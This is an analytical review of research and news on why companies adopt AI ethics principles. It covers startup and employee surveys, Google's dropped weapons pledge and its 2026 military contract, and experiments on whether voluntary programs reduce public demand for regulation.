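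Better employee relations came last of the six kinds of value in the survey. This is evidence against the idea that companies adopt principles to attract staff, but most respondents worked on privacy and data governance, so they dealt with regulation every day and may know little about recruitment. The job postings that Ahmed and Jia (2024) collected for *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* are a more direct source on recruitment.

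Startups are a useful contrast because they have less money to spend on appearances. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed AI startups around the world in early 2021 and got 225 responses (a 6% response rate). Of the 160 startups in their results summary, 93 had AI principles. Because of those principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had dropped training data and 10 had dismissed an employee.

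Bessen and colleagues give these as 23%, 21% and 7% of all 160 startups. But they asked only startups with principles, and among those the shares are about 40%, 35% and 11%. More than half of that group had experienced at least one of these negative consequences.

These acts would be costly signals, but the only evidence for them is the startups' own accounts. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of them might have happened without any principles. Founders might also prefer to remember turning down an unprofitable customer as an ethical decision.

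Bessen and colleagues compared startups of similar size, age and location. Those that shared data with a large technology firm were about 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles, and those that had already changed their staffing or deleted data to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were about 24 points more likely. Both groups were also more likely to have dropped training data because of their principles.

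The link with the GDPR may be a selection effect, since startups that had already organized themselves to obey a privacy law might comply better with an AI law whatever their principles. The survey collected data only once, so it cannot show which came first.

The link with large technology firms suggests that some startups may adopt principles because of pressure from a business partner. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large firms may prefer to share data with startups that have principles, because this reduces the large firms' own liability, and that they may also simply pass on their norms. In the first case, a startup's principles are something like a requirement for getting data, so we can learn more from them about the data supplier than about the startup's founders.

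### What happens to principles inside a company

Interviews are more informative about how employees carry out principles day to day, because employees see that work directly. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed did not want to be recorded. This could bias the results in either direction. The people with the worst stories may have had the strictest agreements, but unhappy employees may also have been keener to talk.

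Ali and colleagues found three main obstacles, the most basic of which was that product launches came first. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model and the launch was close. Coworkers were rarely hostile to ethics staff's suggestions but said they had to get the product out. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

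Companies also rewarded what they could measure. One interviewee, called James in the study, had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence concrete enough to justify lower engagement. When another interviewee recommended tools for testing fairness, engineers asked what score they needed to reach, and there was often no clear answer.

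Frequent reorganizations caused further trouble, because ethics staff relied on personal relationships rather than formal authority. James had three bosses in three months.

As a result, individuals took the risks. "Dave" had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, and left because he expected to have to raise the alarm, with nothing to protect him, if a problem emerged around a launch. A director at another large company, who did not work on ethics, said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that such issues "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

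Ali and colleagues call this decoupling and distinguish two forms. In one, staff ignore the policy. In the other, staff carry out the policy but it contributes little to the intended result, as when an ethics team holds its reviews too late to change anything. The second form is harder for outsiders to detect because the company can show that staff are carrying out the policy.

Principles lacked some of the usual supports even in finance, which is more heavily regulated and where firms already have compliance departments. Between December 2019 and July 2020, 49 people who worked with AI at 24 financial organizations were interviewed about what helps organizations put AI principles into practice. Most pointed to support from managers, training and clear procedures for raising concerns. Only three said their employer measured whether it was following its principles, and nobody knew of any reward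 for doing so. In the survey by Hirsch and colleagues three years later, 59% of companies had principles, but only 37% gave employees targeted training and 25% measured their own performance on responsible AI.

None of this shows why the companies adopted principles, but it suggests that follow-through depends heavily on who has the authority to delay a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief based on the same interviews, argues that regulation could help by giving leaders a reason to prioritize ethics and by protecting staff who raise problems. If this is right, a company that follows its own principles poorly might still comply fairly well with a law.

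### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company invents or exaggerates its concern for ethical AI to improve its image. Google faced this accusation in 2019, partly because its AI ethics board allegedly had no real veto. The company quickly abandoned the board after public criticism of its members. In 2020 the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff wrote that ethics in AI served mainly as public relations. Schiff and colleagues point out that the author he cited had only warned that codes of ethics might serve no other purpose.

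Hagendorff also cited an experiment published in 2018 by McNamara and colleagues as evidence that codes have almost no effect. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers considered 11 ethical scenarios. Those who had received a copy of their profession's code of ethics did not make significantly different decisions from those who had not. This result is evidence against the idea that a document improves behavior simply because people read it. But the experiment did not test whether a code helps an employee win an argument with a product manager.

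The main reply to the charge is that a company that has publicly promised fairness gives its staff something to cite when a product is unfair, whatever its reasons for making the promise. The interviews by Wang and colleagues offer some support. One participant described answering a chief executive's letter about "rigor and quality" by presenting responsible AI as a way to achieve both. Another found it easier to raise responsible AI after the company rewrote its values to include a focus on users. The support is indirect because these were general company values rather than AI principles, but a promise that specifically mentions AI ought to be at least as easy to use.

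Ali and colleagues also reject ethics washing as too simple an explanation, because some ethics staff did change products. But the way they did it casts doubt on the idea that principles give staff leverage. "Kate", who had worked in several companies, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because she considered them loaded. She told the teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

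The disagreement arises partly because the charge is about why a company published its principles, while the reply is about what its employees can do with them afterwards. Both could be right about the same company. The charge would matter less if even insincere principles regularly changed products. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often ethics staff changed or stopped a launch before and after their company adopted principles, which none of these interview studies did. Audits of corporate conduct can at least check whether companies kept particular promises.

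If the reply is right, something is lost when a company withdraws a principle, even one it never meant to follow. Since February 2025, Google employees who object to a weapons contract have been unable to cite a current company principle that prohibits it.

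## Hiring data and the signal to staff

Companies rarely admit to publishing AI principles to please job applicants, and the privacy specialists who answer surveys may not know if this was a motive. Job advertisements are less direct evidence, but they cover far more companies. If principles help companies hire AI scientists, the companies that most need these scientists should be the most likely to publish principles. Ahmed and Jia found this pattern, although it could have other causes. Google's record since 2018 provides a second test, because staff pressure preceded a pledge that the company later dropped.

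### What the job postings show

Ahmed and Jia begin with the shortage of AI scientists. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The shortage was worst in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, because few academics had worked on it before 2012. Employees this hard to replace can ask for more than money, and Ahmed and Jia argue that many want their employer to commit to responsible AI. A company may therefore adopt principles even though they can delay products or rule out contracts.

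The study covers 8,734 firms that either held a US patent on AI or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's AI principles and used the Internet Archive to date them. They found 125 sets, published from 2018 to 2022, so about one firm in 70 had any. Ahmed and Jia measured each firm's demand for scientists by the number of US advertisements it placed for AI jobs that required a PhD, averaged over the previous three years. They also linked each firm to its scientific papers and patents.

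The main comparison is much smaller than these numbers suggest. To separate the effect of hiring from that of company size, Ahmed and Jia needed figures on employees, revenue and research spending, which they had for only 496 firms. At most about 85 of those firms had AI principles.

The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, so lower values are stronger evidence of one.

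| What a firm had more of | Change in the odds of having principles, per unit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI job postings requiring a PhD | +22% | 0.004 |
| Deep-learning postings requiring a PhD | +22% | 0.016 |
| Other AI postings requiring a PhD | +6% | 0.576 |
| AI research papers | +30% | 0.001 |
| AI patents | About 0% | 0.700 |
| Papers written with university researchers | +28% | Below 0.001 |
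| Scientists from departments active in responsible AI research | +19% | 0.083 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 in 100 firms have principles, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. A 22% increase raises the odds to 0.064, or about 6 firms in 100. If 50 in 100 firms had principles, the same 22% increase in odds would bring the number to about 55.

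Ahmed and Jia used the logarithm of the number of advertisements, so a "unit" is not one advertisement. If they used the natural logarithm, as is usual, one unit would mean about 2.7 times as many advertisements. But their highest value, 17.1, would then mean 27 million advertisements for AI PhDs from a single firm, so they must have built the measure differently. Because the scale is unclear, the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

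Ahmed and Jia conclude that deep-learning jobs account for the effect, because they found no clear link for other AI jobs. That conclusion fits their argument about bargaining power, but the estimate for other AI jobs is so imprecise that the true link could be as strong as the one for deep learning.

The patent result is more helpful. Ahmed and Jia distinguish scientists who publish AI research, and who tend to speak up about its dangers, from inventors who turn it into patents. If deep involvement in AI were enough to make a company likely to adopt principles, patents should have predicted adoption too.

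### Whether scientists' preferences explain it

Ahmed and Jia reasoned that debate about responsible AI takes place mostly at universities, so if scientists' preferences matter, firms whose scientists have had more contact with that debate should adopt principles more often. They ran two further tests of this. One counted the papers that a firm's researchers had written with university colleagues. The other looked at where its AI scientists had trained, and gave more weight to departments that did a lot of responsible AI research relative to their other AI research. Some of these departments were less prominent in conventional AI research, such as Harvard and the University of Washington, which ranked 11th and 15th in it but were among the top three in responsible AI.

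Both results went in the expected direction, but each has a simpler explanation. A firm that publishes a lot will have many joint papers whatever its scientists think about ethics, and joint papers in all fields predicted adoption about as well as joint papers on AI. The training measure multiplies a department's score by the number of scientists hired, so a firm can score highly just by hiring many scientists. Its p-value of 0.083 is also above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

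Another awkward result is that, in both tests, firms that advertised more for scientists outside AI also tended to be more likely to have AI principles. Those scientists have no obvious reason to demand the principles. Perhaps large research organizations publish more policies of every kind.

Company size is an even stronger predictor. In the model that produced the 22% figure, a firm one standard deviation larger than average (a typical gap between firms) had roughly 3.7 times the odds of having principles. A similar gap in AI postings multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Ahmed and Jia adjusted for size, revenue and research spending, so size alone doesn't explain their finding. But they didn't measure how closely the press and politicians watch a company, and a famous company probably attracts more scrutiny and does more AI hiring than an obscure one of the same size.

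Doing AI research might also make a company more aware of possible harm, and so more likely to publish principles. When the analysis included both research output and demand for deep-learning scientists, only demand predicted publication. This is reasonable evidence against that explanation, but research output and demand are closely related, and a sample with so few adopters can't separate their effects well. The data are also correlational, so companies may have published principles because they needed scientists, or a general decision to invest in AI may have led to both.

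The texts themselves don't look much like attempts to recruit scarce staff. Ahmed and Jia found that companies had converged on privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. Statements this similar don't work as costly signals, because a scientist can't use them to choose between employers. They might still help with hiring if scientists avoid companies that have none.

The paper's latest version appears to be from January 2024, and its data end before companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks. It also measures only adoption, so it can't show whether companies that adopted principles to attract scientists went on to follow them. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) comes slightly closer to measuring conduct. Of the firms that published AI research, 34.5% had published any on responsible AI, and company patents rarely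 cited responsible AI research. This suggests that such research has little influence on products, although a product team could use it without citing it in a patent. The study also compared companies with universities, not firms that have principles with firms that don't.

### Google's pledge as a benefit to staff

Google negotiated with scientists over military work before it had any AI principles. Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the company, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that nobody would use the laboratory's AI for military purposes. The promise was one of the terms on which Google acquired a team with rare expertise.

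The 2018 Project Maven protest was much broader than a demand by a few irreplaceable scientists. More than 4,000 employees signed the letter against the project, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. But such scientists did influence Google's response. On the day Google published its principles, the head of its cloud business wrote that the company had worked closely with its "leading AI researchers" on them and would give up certain government contracts (Greene, 2018, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*).

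That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its principles. It might not have won, so it gave up less than $10 billion. But some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract under staff pressure in 2018, according to a March 2026 news report that Turner quotes.

Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that when Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence instead, and its executives explained that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. Turner writes that Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Google's principles still called for weighing benefits against risks, but Turner objects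 that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later.

### Staff pressure in 2026

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested the new arrangement a year later. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

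Turner tried to stop Google from accepting the terms that Anthropic had refused. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it couldn't replace. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis referred him to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they never evaluated the proposal.

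On 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, as Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported. Google signed a classified deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

The contract says that the military "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses.

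Several people have left since then. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned over similar concerns in October, the same month as Sofia Liguori. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI principles, as 王 (2026) reported in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). In 2018, Google had cited its principles as a reason to turn down military work.

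### Did the pledge go because staff lost power?

If principles are partly a benefit for scarce staff, we would expect companies to weaken them when staff become easier to replace or find it harder to organize. Google's history fits this prediction fairly well. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made protests harder to organize. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the number in 2018. The drop probably exaggerates the decline in concern, because a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal.

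However, the theory is about people who are hard to replace, and it is less clear that they had lost power. The letter's signatories included hundreds of AI researchers, the group whose scarcity is supposed to matter most, and Google signed anyway. Turner thought the company's most valuable scientists still had enormous leverage but that most of them didn't use it. If he is right, scarcity gives staff the means to defend a principle, but a few well-placed people must also be willing to risk their jobs for it.

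Dean left in August 2026. Turner welcomed this as consistent with Dean's pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) described wider trouble at DeepMind around the same time.

By spring 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's contract terms also risked the treatment Anthropic had received. That threat can help explain the April contract, but not the removal of the pledge, which happened a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic.

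Competitors' choices also affect how much power staff have. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all agreed to similar terms, so a Google researcher who wanted to avoid military work would have gained little by moving to any of them. Anthropic, which had refused, was the main alternative. Its refusal was an unusually costly signal to such researchers, although it might have refused out of conviction even if nobody had been watching. Data on how many scientists moved from Google to Anthropic after April, and why, would show whether the signal attracted them.

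At OpenAI, protest had more effect. After the company signed its own Pentagon deal, some employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This suggests staff can still influence military contracts, but the boycott may have mattered more.

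Turner reports that Google dropped a bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, which suggests that some limits can remain without a published pledge. But job applicants can't rely on a limit they don't know about, so unpublished limits do little to attract them.

A single company's history can't show whether principles weaken because staff lose bargaining power, since labor conditions, government pressure and the value of military work all changed over the same few years. The 125 companies in Ahmed and Jia's data would allow a better test. Researchers could record every later revision of the companies' principles and check whether companies that cut back on hiring AI scientists were more likely to weaken them. They would need to separate promises that staff care about, such as limits on weapons, from promises that mainly concern customers, such as privacy. If both weakened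 at the same rate, staff bargaining power would be a poor explanation.

Some DeepMind employees are now seeking bargaining power through unions. In November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to allow a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Scientists who could get what they wanted by threatening to leave would have less need of a union, so the campaign is some evidence that many of them lack that leverage.

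## Experiments on regulation, public opinion and managers

Job postings and Google's history can show that staff pressure and AI principles went together, but not that one caused the other. Experiments are better at showing causes because researchers randomly assign who receives which information. Nobody can randomly assign companies to adopt AI principles, so experimenters have tested smaller steps in the argument. Preemption works only if people want a law less after hearing that companies are restraining themselves, and preparation makes sense as a motive only if managers change their plans after hearing that a law may be coming.

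### How voluntary programs change demand for a law

Malhotra and colleagues tested the first of these ideas on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Respondents read arguments for and against a strict environmental law, such as a ban on plastic containers for food and drink, and said whether they supported it. They then imagined that companies had started a voluntary program and answered the question again. The program was either deep or shallow, and either all or half of the companies in the industry joined. Finally, respondents answered the question for a program that differed only in how many companies joined.

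*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives the wording for all six issues. In the packaging example, a deep program meant containers with at least 70% recycled content and a shallow one meant 30%, when most companies used well under 10%. In the fuel-economy example, the proposed law would require all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020, and carmakers would promise either 50 or 40. Federal rules already required an average of 38 to 39 across cars and light trucks, so the shallow promise of 40 added fairly little.

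The main experiments had 7,335 respondents. Of these, 2,374 were members, donors or email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 had signed an online petition about climate change. Another 1,708 were ordinary US adults. The remaining respondents were officials, in two samples of 923 and 608.

The researchers converted each answer to a scale from 0 (strongest opposition to the law) to 100 (strongest support). The table shows how much support changed from its starting point among the two activist groups and the first sample of officials. Each respondent considered three issues, and the ranges cover the separate estimates for the first, second and third issues.

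| Voluntary program | Audubon affiliates | Petition signers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, deep | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 | −11 to −12 |
| All companies, shallow | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 | −7 to −10 |
| Half the companies, deep | −2 to −3 | −1 | −2 to +1 |
| Half the companies, shallow | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Participation mattered much more than depth. A shallow program that every company joined reduced support several times as much as a deep one that half of them joined. The public also preferred full participation, but did not distinguish between deep and shallow programs. Only the activists clearly gave companies more credit for deeper programs, and a shallow program still reduced their support by at least 10 points.

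In the standard preemption model, campaigners give up only when a law would add too little to be worth fighting for. If voters don't notice depth, an industry can reduce their demand for a law with much less restraint than this model requires, which is worse for the public. Malhotra (2019) likewise concludes that greenwashing by a whole industry may work. He also reports simulations of the political balance between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters dominated in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% with a broad but shallow program and 4% with a broad and deep one. Those percentages depend on how the simulations represent politics, so they mainly illustrate how a modest change in opinion could tip the balance.

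The second sample of officials read about programs joined by 50%, 55%, 75%, 95% or 100% of companies. Full participation lowered their support for a law by 13 or 14 points, depending on the order of the scenarios. The drop was 4 to 6 points at 75% participation and 8 points at 95%, so the effect was roughly two-fifths smaller when just 5% of companies didn't join.

In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that programs had an effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published article, they write more cautiously that the effects were strongest when all did. The caution seems right, because the weak results for half-participation partly reflect the order of the questions. Activists and the first sample of officials reduced their support for a law by 2 to 6 points if they read about the half-joined program first, but not at all if they read about it after a program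 that every company had joined. The order mattered less in the second sample of officials, where the drops were 2 and 4 points. Outside an experiment, people seldom have a complete program in mind for comparison, so partial programs may reduce demand for a law a little more than the averages imply. But if a complete program loses half its members, the public may go back to wanting a law almost as much as it did before the program.

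Asking the same question repeatedly could have encouraged people to change their answers. To test this, the researchers ran two more experiments in March 2018, with 2,016 and 2,012 US adults, in which some respondents skipped the opening question. The programs had about the same effect on these respondents, so the repeated questions don't explain the result.

Other weaknesses are harder to remove. Respondents had to assume that the companies had joined and, in some scenarios, that the program had worked. For example, they were told that wind power companies would change how they ran their turbines "and these changes reduce bird deaths" by 60% or 25%. A real industry would have to persuade people of that. About 9% of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and 6% of those invited to the second. Most worked in local government, and only about 140 of the 1,531 officials were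 federal, although effects in the first sample did not vary much by level of government.

The experiments also measured opinions about a law, which can pass or fail for many other reasons. They show that preemption could work, which makes it sensible for a company to attempt, but they don't show why companies adopt voluntary programs. A company that restrained itself for some other reason would get the same benefit.

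### When corporate action raises support

Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) suggest that announced changes to corporate practice can also increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on the respondent's political orientation. The studies covered politically contested practices of the kind that real companies have adopted, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Dana and Nadler had hypothesized that people might either see the companies' action as a sign that the problem was under control, and want a law less, or notice a problem they had not thought needed a law.

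Differences in design could explain much of the conflict with Malhotra and colleagues. The most important is probably the kind of law each study asked about. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary program. For example, if egg producers announce a switch to cage-free farming, a voter who was worried about the price of eggs might now support a law that requires it, since the producers evidently think they can afford it and the law would only force the remaining producers to follow. The same voter could consistently oppose a ban on egg farming after the announcement, because a milder remedy is already under way.

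What respondents already knew may also matter. People in the environmental experiments usually began by reading that bluefin tuna were at very low levels or that an insecticide was killing bees, so the companies' action could hardly alert them to the problem. It could alert someone who had never thought about how hens live. The 2018 checks count somewhat against this explanation, because people who skipped the opening question reacted in much the same way, but they may have learned of the problem from the program descriptions.

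The wording also differed in emphasis. Malhotra and colleagues asked people whether government should act if all the companies took these steps "without being required by the government", which comes close to suggesting that a requirement is unnecessary. An announcement of a new corporate policy doesn't suggest this, and people may treat it as an endorsement of the practice. Dana and Nadler recommend that legislators use such endorsements when they explain a proposed law to the public.

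Their finding about political orientation makes the average effect harder to interpret. If some groups want a law more after a company acts and others want it less, the average could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on who is in the sample. It is therefore a poor guide to how a legislature will vote, since a few members of one party may decide the result.

Other experiments are similarly mixed. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) agrees with Malhotra and colleagues, but it concerns how companies behave in foreign countries. In an experiment with 1,520 people, however, Mathur (2022) found that information about animal welfare reforms, such as the move to cage-free eggs, had no significant effect on opposition to animal farming. That study measured opposition to a whole industry,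 which is broader than support for a particular law.

The obvious next step is to test both kinds of law in one experiment. Researchers could tell half of the respondents about a voluntary program, then ask some people in each half about a law that copies the program and the rest about a much stricter one. If the type of law explains the conflict, hearing about the program should raise support for the copy and lower it for the stricter law.

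### Whether preemption works for AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments change public support for AI laws. The closest studies test slightly different questions.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might put safety first and leave the rules to technology firms in one country, while the other might put innovation first and give international authority to governments. From thousands of these choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people.

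People cared most about a proposal's aim, and were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety ahead of innovation. Their preference for governments over firms as regulators was about a quarter as large. That preference was absent for AI in the workplace, and people in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by firms. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the rating scale. This leaves some room for companies to preempt regulation, since many people seem willing to accept company rules that aim at safety. But respondents chose who should regulate without being told that companies had already begun to regulate themselves, so the experiment can't show whether that news would reduce demand for a law.

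In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) come closer to testing the effect of reassurance. They randomly gave a representative US sample of 2,142 people either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies. Good news about AI can therefore shift opinions about AI law, but these messages were about what the technology does, and people may be more suspicious of good news about the companies.

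In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure or lacked the information to judge. People this suspicious may not believe that a voluntary program is real, whereas participants in the environmental experiments were told to assume that it was.

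The poll does not test the causal claim, though, because it asked about laws that companies had proposed rather than restraint they had adopted. It also recorded opinions only once and did not compare people who had heard of a voluntary program with people who had not. Someone who distrusts a company's motives can still find a law less urgent because of what the company has done. For example, a voter who thinks tuna companies care only about money might still drop a demand for a ban once the companies stop fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters. The third of respondents with no firm view may also be easier to persuade than the rest.

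The timing could have affected the answers as well. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US government at the time over the safety of a new model. When respondents were asked which they trusted more to judge the model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to say.

High support for AI regulation is not evidence against preemption either. In the same poll, 89% of adults supported making companies disclose safety test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, so support has a lot of room to fall. Environmental activists presumably also supported environmental law strongly at first, and their support fell more than officials' did.

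The kind of law under discussion may matter more than the level of trust. Many popular proposals on AI would require things that leading developers already do to some extent, such as testing their models and publishing the results. California's SB 53 is one such law and resembles those in Dana and Nadler's studies, so voluntary frameworks may have made it easier to pass. A proposal to ban a technology is more like the laws that Malhotra and colleagues used, and voluntary restraint might well weaken support for it.

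*The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, suggests that a milder alternative can reduce support for a ban. When the alternative was to build a local data center with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters supported banning it. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. This 19-point drop is about as large as the biggest effects among environmental activists. A company's voluntary promise might have reduced support for the ban much less, since voters in the same poll preferred required review of AI to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

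That 43-point gap is also much wider than the one Lundgren and Tallberg found between governments and firms. People answering a direct question can state a principle without weighing it against other things they want, as they must in a conjoint experiment. The advocacy group may also have chosen wording that favored its position. The 43-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how strongly voters would resist voluntary rules that came with other benefits.

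Incomplete participation is another obstacle to preemption in AI. Only twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks in December 2025, so at most 60% of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had one. In the environmental experiments, participation rates between 55% and 75% hardly changed officials' minds. Perhaps the public would count only the few companies whose products it uses, and participation might then look almost complete. But in that case, one famous company that refused to join, or left, would badly damage the scheme.

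A survey experiment could inexpensively test whether voluntary commitments change public support for a law. Verasight randomly varied the wording of another question in its June poll, about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when the question did not name the senator behind the proposal and 64% when it did. To test voluntary commitments the same way, pollsters could tell some respondents that every leading AI company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, tell others that half of them do, and tell the rest nothing. They could then ask everyone about a law that requires testing. Another group could read that an auditor had found companies breaking their promises before answering the same question. If that group supported the law more than the people who were told nothing, breaking commitments would be worse for the industry than making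 none.

### How managers react to news of regulation

Preparation happens inside companies, so studying it requires a different kind of evidence. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with more than a thousand US managers. They randomly assigned managers to see different information about AI regulation, or none, then asked them about ethical issues and their plans for AI.

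Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* describes the four versions. One was about a possible general law like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make large firms assess their own AI systems. Another was about rules from the agency that regulates the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare. The third was a reminder that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights already covers AI, and the last was about data privacy law like California's.

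All four versions made managers attach more importance to safety. None made them attach more importance to layoffs and other labor issues, and the results for privacy, bias and transparency varied by version. Brookings suggests that managers respond most readily to concrete, measurable issues. If so, news of a coming law would lead to more work on preventing accidents than on fairness.

Managers also divided up an imaginary AI budget. On average they gave about 15% to developing an AI strategy, which could include ethical issues. Every version except the one on privacy raised that share by two to three percentage points, mostly at the expense of training staff to use AI and buying AI software. Managers who had read about regulation also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical staff.

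The experiment supports the idea that companies write AI principles to prepare for regulation, because the prospect of a law changed what managers intended to do before any law required it. It also avoids a problem with interviews, in which people may describe their past decisions as more farsighted than they were. The researchers didn't have to rely on managers' explanations, since they could compare managers who had read about regulation with managers who had not.

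The link to AI principles is still indirect, because the managers did not say whether they would publish any, and money for AI strategy could pay for several things. A company would need a strategy whether it wanted to obey the coming law or persuade legislators not to pass it. The version about existing law also raised spending on strategy about as much as the prospect of new legislation did, although it gave managers no new law to prepare for. Perhaps any mention of legal risk makes managers more careful, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of anticipating a law than it first seems.

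Managers could also reduce their legal risk by using less AI. On average, they expected to introduce AI into about 3.4 business processes in the following year, and all four versions lowered that number. The trade-off between ethical concern and adoption was stronger in smaller firms, which have less money to deal with new rules. It did not appear in the automotive and transport industry, where managers seemed optimistic about AI whatever they read about regulation.

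If real companies behave this way, expected regulation will change which companies researchers can study. Small firms that worry about the rules may put off using AI and never need principles, while large firms go ahead and publish some. When the law arrives, the firms with principles will be mostly large ones that could afford to prepare. They may comply well for that reason alone, and this selection effect makes early adoption hard to interpret.

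Cuéllar and colleagues measured intentions shortly after people had read about regulation, and the effect might fade within weeks. In practice, managers also need their colleagues to approve a new budget. The study came out in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and companies have since faced much more pressure to adopt AI. A manager who would have delayed a project in 2022 might now feel unable to, and might spend more on preparing for the law instead.

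## What earlier industries show about early and late joiners

Older industries have left longer records than experiments, in which managers can describe their plans but researchers seldom find out whether they carry them out. US chemical companies and electric utilities joined voluntary environmental schemes between 1989 and the late 1990s. Researchers have compared companies that joined at the start, joined later or stayed out, and had emissions data for all three groups. In one of the schemes, early joiners had lower emissions than companies that stayed out, but membership alone was a poor indicator of how a company behaved.

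### Utilities that joined early and late

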